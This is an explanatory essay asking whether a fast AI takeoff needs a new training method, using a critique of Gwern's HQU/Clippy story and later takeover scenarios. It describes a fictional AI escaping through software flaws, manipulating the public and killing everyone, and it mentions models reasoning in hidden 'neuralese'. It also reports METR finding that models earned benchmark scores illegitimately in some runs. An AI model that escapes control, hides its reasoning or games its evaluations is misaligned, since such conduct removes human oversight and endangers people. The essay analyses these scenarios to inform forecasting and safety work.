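# Does a Fast AI Takeoff Need a New Training Method, or Would Scaled-Up Current Models Be Enough?

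## Fast takeoff, training methods and what is being asked

An AI takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human ability and AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is usually called superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months. A gradual takeoff lasts years or longer and produces many intermediate systems, each somewhat better than the last and most of them in use before the next one arrives.

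The main argument for expecting a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Codex, an OpenAI programming model, as an example. If Codex does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, later systems might do 2%, then 5%, then 50%. An AI that can do anything a person can do would do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. If the gains come from better software alone, without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, adds that such a loop could run inside a laboratory and compress years of progress into months or weeks before it had much effect on the wider economy.

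Definitions of takeoff speed differ, and some disputes about takeoff are partly disputes about definitions. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, according to Sarma and colleagues. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. A takeoff lasting several weeks falls between fast and moderate, though many people would call it fast. Bostrom cared about duration because it affects how much time people have to react. According to the essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he expected a slow takeoff to let governments respond and developers test stronger systems step by step.

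Other writers measure takeoff by changes in the economy or the labour market. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. A takeoff can therefore be gradual, in the sense of having no sudden jump, and still leave little time. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and being able to readily automate 100%.

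### Two ways to update a model

A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed rule that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the parameters so that the outputs score better, and the optimiser is the procedure that makes the changes. Developers train nearly all large models with some variant of one optimiser, gradient descent. Evolutionary search is an alternative. A model with two parameters can show the difference between them.

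The model has two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. The training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the correct answer 10. The parameters start at a = 1 and b = 2, so the output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is 5 too low. If the error is the square of that difference, it is 25.

Gradient descent computes how the error changes with each parameter. Here the slope is −10 for a and −20 for b, so raising either one lowers the error, and b has twice the effect. The optimiser then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, a rises by 0.5 and b by 1. The new output is 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, and the error drops from 25 to 6.25.

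Evolutionary search computes no slopes. It makes copies of the model, changes each copy at random, and measures how well each one does:

| Variant | Change to a | Change to b | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 49 |

The crudest version keeps variant 3, discards the rest and repeats from there. Evolution strategies, the version that matters most for large models, use all four results. The average error is 27.5. Variants 3 and 1 had errors 18.5 and 11.5 below the average, while variants 2 and 4 were 8.5 and 21.5 above it. The method weights each random change by these differences, counting above-average errors as negative, and averages the results. Even variant 4, the worst of the four, is useful because its poor result is evidence for raising b. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by about 0.39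 and b by about 1.06, which again gives an output of 7.5 and an error of 6.25.

The two methods end on the same error by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen. Their directions differ slightly. Gradient descent raised b exactly twice as much as a, while the evolution strategy raised it about 2.7 times as much. A different set of random changes would have given the evolution strategy a different direction. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies essentially this procedure to language models with billions of parameters, except that it divides the scores by their spread before averaging.

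In a real network, the slopes come from backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts backpropagation, which computes exact derivatives, with evolution strategies, which need only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model from input to output). Evolutionary search can therefore work with any score, including one that has no slope to follow.

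### Outer loop and inner loop

Everything in the example so far happens in the outer loop, which is the training procedure. The inner loop is any learning the trained system does while it runs, without changing its parameters.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes the two layers with two examples in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When engineers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that chooses moves from the pixels. When the human brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. Byrnes uses "inner algorithm" to mean the whole trained system, whether or not it learns anything. The Pac-Man player may have no inner loop, since it can play well from fixed habits, but the brain certainly has one, because a person can read a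 book and know more afterwards without any further natural selection.

Meta-learning is training that produces a system with a good inner loop, meaning that the system picks up new tasks quickly. An early example among language models was OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which could take on an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input. The distinction matters for takeoff because the two loops run at very different speeds. A large training run takes months, so a gain that depends on one can't arrive in an afternoon, but a gain from learning inside a running system might.

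### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and its size, training data and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It usually takes the form of a power law, in which each doubling of an input reduces the error by the same fraction. For example, if each doubling of compute cut the error by 5% (an invented figure), ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would leave roughly 60% of the original error, and ten more would leave roughly 36%. The error would keep falling, but each 5% cut would take twice as much additional compute as the one before.

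For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can forecast this error well over a wide range, but a scaling law does not show which abilities come with a given error, or whether they appear smoothly or all at once. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), names this gap between scale and capabilities as the main uncertainty about scaling.

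Forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that other published estimates are higher.

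A scaling law is specific to the learning method it was measured on. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that LSTMs follow a different curve from transformers, a newer neural network design, in the paper that made scaling laws famous. A new paradigm is a learning method different enough from today's large language models that their scaling laws do not carry over to it, so today's curves would be a poor guide to what happens after one arrives.

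### How companies train the strongest models of late 2026

The recipe has two main parts. In pretraining, a very large transformer learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Several further stages follow, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

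Companies keep most of the details of how they train their models private. Anthropic, for instance, describes the training data of its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. But there is little doubt that companies use gradient descent. Even *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which is about a rival method, describes backpropagation of gradients as the typical way to train and fine-tune language models. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes what counts as a good output, but gradient descent still updates the parameters.

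A model's parameters normally stay frozen after training. A model with frozen parameters can learn during use only in its inner loop, from the text in its context and any notes or tools it can use.

### Two questions in one

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the takeoff begins in an experiment on evolutionary search. Readers have wondered whether a very large model trained by gradient descent would have led to the same outcomes. They are asking both whether scaled-up gradient training can reach the abilities the story describes and whether it would reach them suddenly. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between the "capability crux" (whether scaling existing methods is sufficient) and the "takeoff crux" (how quickly capabilities rise after reaching human level).

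Neither answer settles the other, and each of the four combinations is coherent:

| | Far beyond human level within months | Far beyond human level only over years |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up gradient training is enough | A large language model takes over most AI research, and the feedback loop runs away | Each model speeds up research a little more than the last, with no jump |
| It needs a different method | Someone finds a much better learning algorithm, and little further work separates it from superintelligence | The new algorithm starts out weak and improves through years of ordinary research |

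When human-level AI will arrive is also a separate question. Byrnes guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away, but still expects a very sharp takeoff once the right algorithm exists. Someone else could expect human-level AI next year and slow progress after that.

The boundary between the table's rows is less clear than it looks. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods, unchanged, will not reach human-level AI, and they list additions researchers are working on, such as better memory and learning that continues after deployment. They count these as evolutions of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely novel architecture or optimisation procedure. On that reading, "scaled-up current models" has to include a good deal of ordinary improvement, or hardly anyone would defend it. "A different method" can also mean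 two things, each of which needs its own evidence: training the same kind of network with another optimiser, as when evolution strategies replace gradient descent, or using a different learning algorithm altogether.

AI progress can also be sudden for different reasons, such as a feedback loop in research or an abrupt change within a single training run. In grokking, for example, a model suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. A jump like that on one task is far from a takeoff, though it could easily start one in a story.

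"The same outcomes", finally, can mean four things:

- The abilities reached. Could the gradient-trained system do what the other one does? Byrnes's test is whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.
- The speed, or how long the rise from human level takes.
- The warning given beforehand. This depends on whether weaker systems of the same kind come first and whether outsiders get to see them. A quick rise could follow years of visible progress, and a slower one could stay hidden in a laboratory.
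- The number of groups that could do it. Training a leading language model takes giant data centres, which few firms have. Byrnes expects a better algorithm to need so little compute that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence.

Two training methods can produce the same abilities and still differ on the other three, which cover almost everything a government would want to know. A person who answers "yes, the same" may therefore be right only about the abilities.

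Three views dominate the debate. Branwen argued in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple networks trained with simple learning algorithms become ever more intelligent when they are large enough and trained on enough varied data, so gradient training needs no exotic replacement. Byrnes holds that large language models will never become intelligent enough for a takeoff, and that a different and far more efficient learning algorithm will cause a sharper one with less warning. Christiano and others who expect gradual progress answer that, whatever the training method, weaker versions of any powerful system will come first and change the world before it arrives.

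## The 2022 story and whether its evolutionary search does any work

Branwen wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in reply to an online discussion thread. The post that introduces it on the forum LessWrong invites readers to imagine a hard (fast) takeoff "using only known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". The plot should therefore not depend on any discovery that researchers had not yet made. The post drew more than a hundred comments, and some commenters question whether the plot follows that rule.

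The story opens at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company. A researcher there has written a paper on evolutionary search in automated machine learning (auto-ML), in which a program chooses the design or settings of a learning system. A reviewer asks for error bars because scores varied widely across the earlier runs and a few were anomalously high. The researcher grudgingly starts another experiment with a system called HQU.

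Readers outline the rest of the plot in their comments. HQU comes across texts about Clippy, whose name refers to both Microsoft's old paperclip assistant and a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. It considers that it might be Clippy and calculates that taking over the world would bring an enormous reward. It escapes through software vulnerabilities, distracts people through social media, seizes the internet, kills everyone and starts covering the world in computers.

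### What nostalgebraist asked

The most probing comment is by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who had read many of the papers the story links to but still could not form a picture of HQU that fit everything in the text.

The first problem is that the story doesn't make clear which of its nested layers of learning HQU is. An evolutionary search loops over variants, and in auto-ML each variant is often trained as well, which adds a second loop. But in a section headed "1 Day", something remembers a history of many random environments and datasets. To nostalgebraist, this sounds like a "Meta-RNN", a recurrent network that carries its memory from one task to the next and learns new tasks that way. That would add another layer of learning.

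The story is also unclear about what the search changes. It mentions "binary blobs" and "GPU primitives", the basic operations of the chips that train neural networks. If the search flips single bits in a blob, it works at a lower level than those operations. If the operations make up a program that produces blobs, something else must be improving that program. And if HQU is a single blob that persists across many tasks, the program is redundant because it takes no input and always returns the same blob. The whole experiment can then be described as a search over blobs.

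nostalgebraist then asks why anyone would give up gradients. If gradient descent runs the outermost loop, the evolutionary search has no obvious place. If evolution runs it, the experiment departs from the trends that the story is supposed to extend. Machine learning in 2022 mostly meant making a system differentiable, so that small changes in its parameters have computable effects, and then applying gradient descent. Chip designers built hardware for that procedure, and the published scaling laws assumed it. (The reviewer's interest in batch size is a further puzzle, since that idea comes from gradient training.) nostalgebraist calls evolutionary search the "stupidest" optimisation process available, and wonders why researchers decades later would choose it.

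nostalgebraist then asks whether anything in the story from "1 Day" onward would fail to happen in an enormous GPT or MuZero, both of which are trained by gradient descent. MuZero is a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and video games by building a model of its environment and planning inside it. If something would fail to happen, nostalgebraist adds, the story contains an interesting implicit claim about what popular methods can't do.

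### Which events need the search

Most of the events that readers describe depend on abilities that have no special connection with evolution:

| Event | What HQU needs for it | Could a gradient-trained system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It comes to suspect that it is Clippy | Knowledge of what people have written about AI | Yes, from training on web text |
| It estimates the reward for taking over the world | A learned model of how actions lead to reward | Yes, MuZero has one for its games |
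| It remembers many earlier tasks | Memory that outlasts a single task | Yes, in a recurrent network; a model with frozen parameters has only its context and notes |
| It breaks into other computers and copies itself | Skill with software and its flaws | Nothing in the plot ties this to the optimiser |
| It becomes far more capable during one experiment | A sudden gain from training | Disputed |

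Some readers doubted the second event for other reasons. One argued that rewards strengthen whatever a system has just done, so a trained system would repeat what worked before and would not necessarily work out how to get the largest possible reward. This objection to the plot is fair, but it applies whether gradient descent or evolution makes the changes.

Another reader, LGS, questioned the story's use of MuZero as an example of a network learning to search through possible moves by itself, since MuZero's programmers wrote the search by hand. nostalgebraist replied that the hand-written search finds better moves than the network's first choices, and that training teaches the network to predict those better moves. The network may therefore learn to do some searching itself. LGS wanted stronger evidence, such as the network beating humans at Go with the hand-written search switched off.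 If LGS is right, a giant MuZero would still need its hand-written search, but that would not be a reason to replace gradient descent in the outer loop.

Evolutionary search could matter much only for the event in the last row of the table. nostalgebraist makes a similar complaint about that event, which is that the story attributes the jump to grokking although other kinds of sudden gain would also have worked.

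### The dilemma

If the plot does not need evolutionary search, the story is really about a very large network of a familiar kind. Its plausibility then depends on whether such networks acquire these abilities and whether they do so abruptly. Finding the evolutionary search far-fetched would be no reason to dismiss the rest of the story.

If the plot does need evolutionary search, the story implies that scaled-up gradient training would fall short, but it contains no argument for this. The implication also fits badly with the promise to use only known effects. Evolutionary auto-ML existed by 2022, so the method itself was known. But nobody had shown that it could outdo large gradient-trained networks when given more compute, which is the scaling effect the plot would require.

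Branwen's other writing supports the reading that the search is decoration. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued two years earlier that large networks with simple training would be enough. The story's preface, as nostalgebraist quotes it, says that the plot draws on research into scaling, self-supervised learning (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), reinforcement learning and meta-learning. Evolutionary search is not on that list. The narrator also describes a later version of Clippy as a vast pile of numbers that mindless optimisation produced from a small seed program, which would describe a language model equally well.

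Branwen replied to several others in the discussion but does not appear to have answered nostalgebraist. The reading of the search as decoration is therefore an inference from the text and Branwen's earlier views.

### The compute objection

nostalgebraist also points out that evolutionary search needs a huge number of inner runs to get anywhere, even on simple problems. A world that can afford them can afford very powerful ordinary models too. So why have those models not "already eaten the world"?

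Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Let one unit be the compute needed to train the strongest ordinary model of some year. A search with 1,000 generations of 1,000 variants, each trained on that scale, costs a million units. The same million could go on other things:

| Use of a million units | Training runs | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search over full-size learners | 1,000,000 | 1 unit |
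| One ordinary model | 1 | 1,000,000 units |
| Small tests to choose the settings, then one ordinary model | 1,000 tests of 100 units each, then 1 | 900,000 units |

A millionfold increase in compute is about 20 doublings, so under the invented scaling law used earlier, the single large model has about 36% of the error of an ordinary one-unit model. The search's winner would have to learn enough better than its ordinary counterpart to make up the whole difference.

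The history leading up to the experiment is also a problem. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate, the search becomes feasible six years after the first one-unit model. In the meantime, companies could have trained ordinary models of 10 units, then 100, and so on. By the time HQU appeared, people would have spent years with ordinary models far larger than any learner in the search. HQU could surprise them only if those models had turned out unexpectedly weak.

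Actual practice resembles the last row of the table. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using human evolution to predict how AI will develop. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in ability that leaves safety methods behind. Pope writes that the best way known to turn compute into ability is to train one big model, and that splitting the compute over millions of tiny ones wastes most of it. Developers first use small models to tune the training procedure. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 combined used as much compute as the final training run.

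The objection is strong, but it assumes that each inner run takes about as much compute as training a leading model. There are three ways to avoid the objection's conclusion, and each changes the story.

The inner runs could be very small. If each one used a millionth of a unit, the whole search would use one unit, and a company could run it before it could build a giant model. The search might find a better learning rule at small scale, which the company would then apply at large scale. The danger would come from the new rule, and a person who thought of the same rule without a search would lead to the same events. The story would then be a version of Byrnes's view that a takeoff will come from a new learning algorithm.

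Alternatively, the inner runs might be the short tests of an evolution strategy, with no training from scratch. If each test used a ten-thousandth of a unit, a million of them would use 100 units, which is large but no longer absurd. This reading fits poorly with "1 Day", where HQU seems to have built up its picture of the world from long experience. nostalgebraist asks whether each run discards that picture, so that the next run has to rebuild it. If so, the tests must be long, and the total rises back towards a million units.

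Or a technical ceiling or a law, for example, could have held ordinary models back. A ceiling would amount to the unstated claim about gradient training. A reader raised the legal possibility in the discussion of *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a critical essay about the story. The reader found it somewhat implausible that one engineer would train Clippy in a world without many specialised rivals, and thought the story must rely on regulation that kept people from training larger models.

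The essay makes a related objection about hacking. If a general-purpose model can discover how to break into computers, then thousands of models built for that purpose should have discovered the same tricks earlier, and defenders should have fixed the flaws. The essay calls the opposite assumption a "single actor world" mistake. Its critics replied that GPT-2, a general language model, had beaten specialised systems at many language tasks. They also pointed out that people who find security flaws often sell them to governments instead of reporting them. Both replies weaken the claim that no easy targets would remain. But they don't answer the compute objection, because they don't explain why HQU would be the first powerful general model.

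### What the search might add

A defender of the story can say that the search makes a lucky result more likely. The reviewer complains that results vary widely from run to run and that a few are anomalously good. Suppose that one run in 100,000 produces something extraordinary. A company that trains ten large models a year would wait 10,000 years for one on average, while a search with a million runs would produce about ten. This would explain why the story's takeoff begins without warning, in an experiment that its own researcher considers a chore.

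However, the luck comes from the number of runs, so gradient descent could produce it too. A company could use gradient descent to train a million small networks, each with different settings and a different random start. The lucky network would still have to outperform the one large model that the company could train for the same money.

A second defence is that evolution might produce a way of learning that nobody designed. Branwen had explored such arrangements before writing the story, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes systems where a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and restrains a faster inner one that may be pursuing the wrong thing. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes an extreme version in AI, where the inner program might use reinforcement learning and search through possible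 plans without its makers knowing that it did either. HQU could be a system of that kind.

Byrnes considers this an unlikely way to build human-level AI, and explained why when a critic in the discussion of that essay pointed to *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2021), in which an evolutionary search rediscovered a standard learning method. Byrnes replied that the researchers had set up the search so that this method was among the options. By Byrnes's calculation, the search contributed at most 104 bits of information, about as much as 13 typed characters. Humans wrote the rest of the learning system, probably thousands of lines of code. For HQU to be a mystery to its makers, the search would have to contribute far more information.

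The best case for the search is that it would explain a sudden jump, and it comes from Pope's argument against evolutionary analogies. Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain updates twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each evolutionary step. Human culture let people pass on some of their learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope concludes that any training process with this structure would necessarily show a sharp jump once its inner learners could build on what earlier ones had learned.

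On one reading, HQU fits the description. It is an inner learner that the experiment would normally discard, and by escaping and copying itself it keeps what it has learned. An ordinary language model would gain much less from this, because training has already stored most of its knowledge in its parameters. The evolutionary search would then matter to the plot because it would help explain the speed of the takeoff, even if gradient descent could reach all the same abilities.

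This makes the experiment hard to believe. Pope compares giving the inner loop billions of times more optimisation than the outer one to using landmines as hubcaps, and considers it a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about how capable the AI is. Actual two-level methods use far smaller ratios. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known example, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more compute than the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's work. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible through AI that does AI research or gathers its own training data, neither of which needs an evolutionary search.

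Because the story is fiction, Branwen also had more freedom with its technical details. He considered publishing it twice on the same page, first without its links to research papers and then with them. Readers would first dismiss the details as technobabble, then discover how many were based on real papers. For this to work, each detail has to be real, but the details don't have to fit together into one machine that could be built.

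Branwen gave a similar answer to a cryptography researcher, who had objected that HQU would run at least 100,000 times slower once it had spread itself over rented computers. Branwen replied that volunteers training small models over the internet had seen a slowdown of more like five times, and that Clippy could in any case train in whatever way worked. The same answer would cover the evolutionary search, as one of many routes to a dangerous system. This is a reasonable defence of a story, but it is less help to someone who wants to use the story as evidence, because listing real components doesn't show that they work together. nostalgebraist's questions were a fair response to a preface that encouraged readers to take the research seriously.

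### How other takeover scenarios train their AI

Three later scenarios don't use evolutionary search, which is further evidence that a takeover plot doesn't need it. They differ in how much they add to existing methods.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, describes a scenario in which an AI company trains one powerful neural network on many difficult tasks at once, including software development, novel writing, game playing and forecasting, and uses human feedback to score its work. Cotra calls this method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and chooses it as the most straightforward route that needs very little innovation. She argues that if companies race ahead with it and take no specific precautions, an AI takeover is more likely than not.

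*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts from language models and reinforcement learning, then introduces new techniques. One of its fictional models never finishes training, because the company updates its parameters every day. A later model thinks partly in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers back to itself where present models would write out their reasoning in words. It also learns by using a lot of computing time to solve hard problems, then training on the results so that it can reach similar answers faster. AI systems doing research help to make these advances, which is how the scenario gets from existing methods to a fast takeoff.

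In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in numbers instead of words, and gets better results the more copies of it run in parallel. The trouble begins when its developer lets it work on hard problems with an enormous number of chips at once.

By late 2026, companies were using some of these elements in full and others only in part:

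| Training or design element | Scenario | In use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search as the main training method | Branwen's story | No leading developer has reported it |
| One large network, trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | Cotra, *AI 2027* | Yes |
| Training on the model's own best work | *AI 2027* | In part: companies train on synthetic data |
| Parameters that change every day after release | *AI 2027* | Not normally: parameters stay frozen |
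| Long-term memory | *AI 2027*, Sable | In part, through notes and tools |
| Reasoning in numbers instead of words | *AI 2027*, Sable | Researchers have built prototypes; developers disclose little about their leading models |
| Many copies working on one problem | *AI 2027*, Sable | Yes, though without the dramatic gains that Sable gets from it |

Like HQU's evolutionary search, the additions in *AI 2027* and the Sable story give a familiar kind of system a new ability shortly before events speed up. They are easier to defend against nostalgebraist's objections because they all extend gradient-trained language models. Neither scenario needs an explanation for why researchers gave up the method that worked, or why people failed to notice what was coming in a world full of large ordinary models.

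Cotra's scenario is the clearest test of whether a story needs a new training method, because it doesn't include one. It shows that a writer can construct a detailed path to takeover from ordinary training. But takeover differs from fast takeoff, and Cotra's argument does not require the AI to go from human level to far beyond it within months. It assumes that human feedback on diverse tasks keeps working as companies make the models larger and the tasks harder, until the models can do advanced scientific research by themselves.

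## The view that scaled-up gradient-trained models are enough

Cotra's assumption that ordinary training keeps working at larger sizes is a form of the scaling hypothesis. Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The gains from size weren't tailing off by then, though he writes that he had expected them to be. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks, an ability nobody had designed into it.

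Branwen defends the strong version of the hypothesis, in which a network design that works at any size needs only more compute and data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, size matters a great deal, but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind, such as memory or planning, and then fit the parts together.

### Why predicting text should lead to general ability

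Branwen's argument starts from how a language model improves at prediction. He measures its error in bits per character, where each bit is one yes-or-no question's worth of uncertainty about the next character. His rough figures are:

| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it guesses at random |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
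| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What a human reader brings to the same task |

The more impressive an ability is, the less it tends to improve a language model's predictions. Learning letter frequencies reduces prediction error by about three bits. Always matching "he" or "she" to the right name reduces it by less than 0.02 bits, and remembering that a character died ten sentences ago reduces it by far less than that. But a model that has made all the easy gains can improve only by making the hard ones. To match a human reader, it would have to predict passages that depend on cause and effect, on logic, or on what a dozen scheming characters believe about one another.

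At first, a network memorises the sums in its training data. A general method for addition takes up about as much of the network's capacity as tens of thousands of memorised sums, so memorising uses less capacity while the network has seen only a few. Text from the whole web contains too many sums to memorise, and the network eventually learns the general method instead. On this account, a larger network has room for many candidate solutions at once, and the superficial ones fail on varied data.

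The argument describes what a near-perfect predictor must know, but it doesn't show that training will ever produce one. Branwen saw this weakness himself and compared the argument to a magic trick. The necessary text might not exist, the network might have to be impossibly large, or the design might be incapable of abstraction. The evidence changed his mind, and in a 2024 conversation, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he calls GPT-3 the crucial test because, if the hypothesis were wrong, a scale-up that large should have produced something unimpressive.

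GPT-3 passed, but predicting a model's error is not the same as predicting its abilities. Branwen calculated in 2020 that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower GPT-3's error from about 1.73 to 1.24 on the measure its makers used, a 28% cut. He said he didn't know what new abilities this would bring and knew of nobody who did.

In the 2024 interview, Branwen went further and denied that there is a master algorithm for intelligence. In his view, learning is a search through an enormous number of small programs, each suited to a narrow problem, and a more intelligent system can search more of them. Patel objected that his smartest friends seem to have more general ability, not a longer list of tricks. Branwen replied that this general ability is just compute. If he is right, there is no undiscovered learning rule that would make present methods obsolete, and an experiment like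 HQU's could not find one.

In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that he used to be very interested in automated searches for better network designs, but concludes that all that work wasted compute compared with scaling up a standard model. He wrote this in the same year as the story, which makes it even harder to read HQU's evolutionary search as his real forecast. The follow-up's predictions have a mixed record, which he has marked up in later notes. He was wrong that large companies would be too nervous to give the public direct access to their models. He also expected larger image models to stop being fooled by doctored inputs, which remains unproven. But he did name mathematics as a field where progress might suddenly speed up.

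### What gradient-trained models did in 2026

HQU's takeover requires long work without supervision, skill at finding software flaws, some ability to influence people, and original research.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the first of these with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the figure describes how hard the tasks are. Models usually finish them several times faster than a person would. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

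That estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

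A 50% success rate is a low bar for an AI trying to take over the world. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May report from METR, which found that the best public models could complete tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 1.5-hour tasks at 80%. METR thought it likely that companies' unreleased models had reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. Reviewers also found that the model had earned its score illegitimately in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

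METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale. A curve through both published figures gives odds of success of (12/t)^(2/3) for a task that takes a person t hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, 99% success would be limited to tasks that take a person about 44 seconds or less. This is only a rough indication, as METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more short tasks. An AI in the middle of an escape also might not get a second attempt, whereas a programmer's assistant can check its work and try again.

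Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted patches for them. The flaws were the kind that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. An escaping system would first need a way into each machine, and defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws. Still, ordinary training produced the ability to find flaws, which is the ability HQU depends on most.

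Persuasion depends mainly on a good model of what people believe and want, and the scaling hypothesis predicts that scaled-up models will learn one because they need it to predict what people write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in 2023 that within three years an hour's conversation with a model would be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Dwarkesh Patel agreed that this had come true when he interviewed Amodei again in February 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. HQU's plan to distract the public would require changing people's minds on a large scale, which is a higher standard than talking like an educated person.

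Original research went furthest in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down in finite time. They also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. But METR's tests that month found a large gap in judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

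### Whether this is still the same method

Critics object that the models behind these results are more than enlarged versions of GPT-3. Companies have increased pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the computation a model uses while it answers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the governance research group Oxford AIGI, dates the end of rapid growth in pretraining to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. Reinforcement learning produced the large gains in reasoning and independent work in models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) also credit the major gains of late 2025 to more reinforcement learning.

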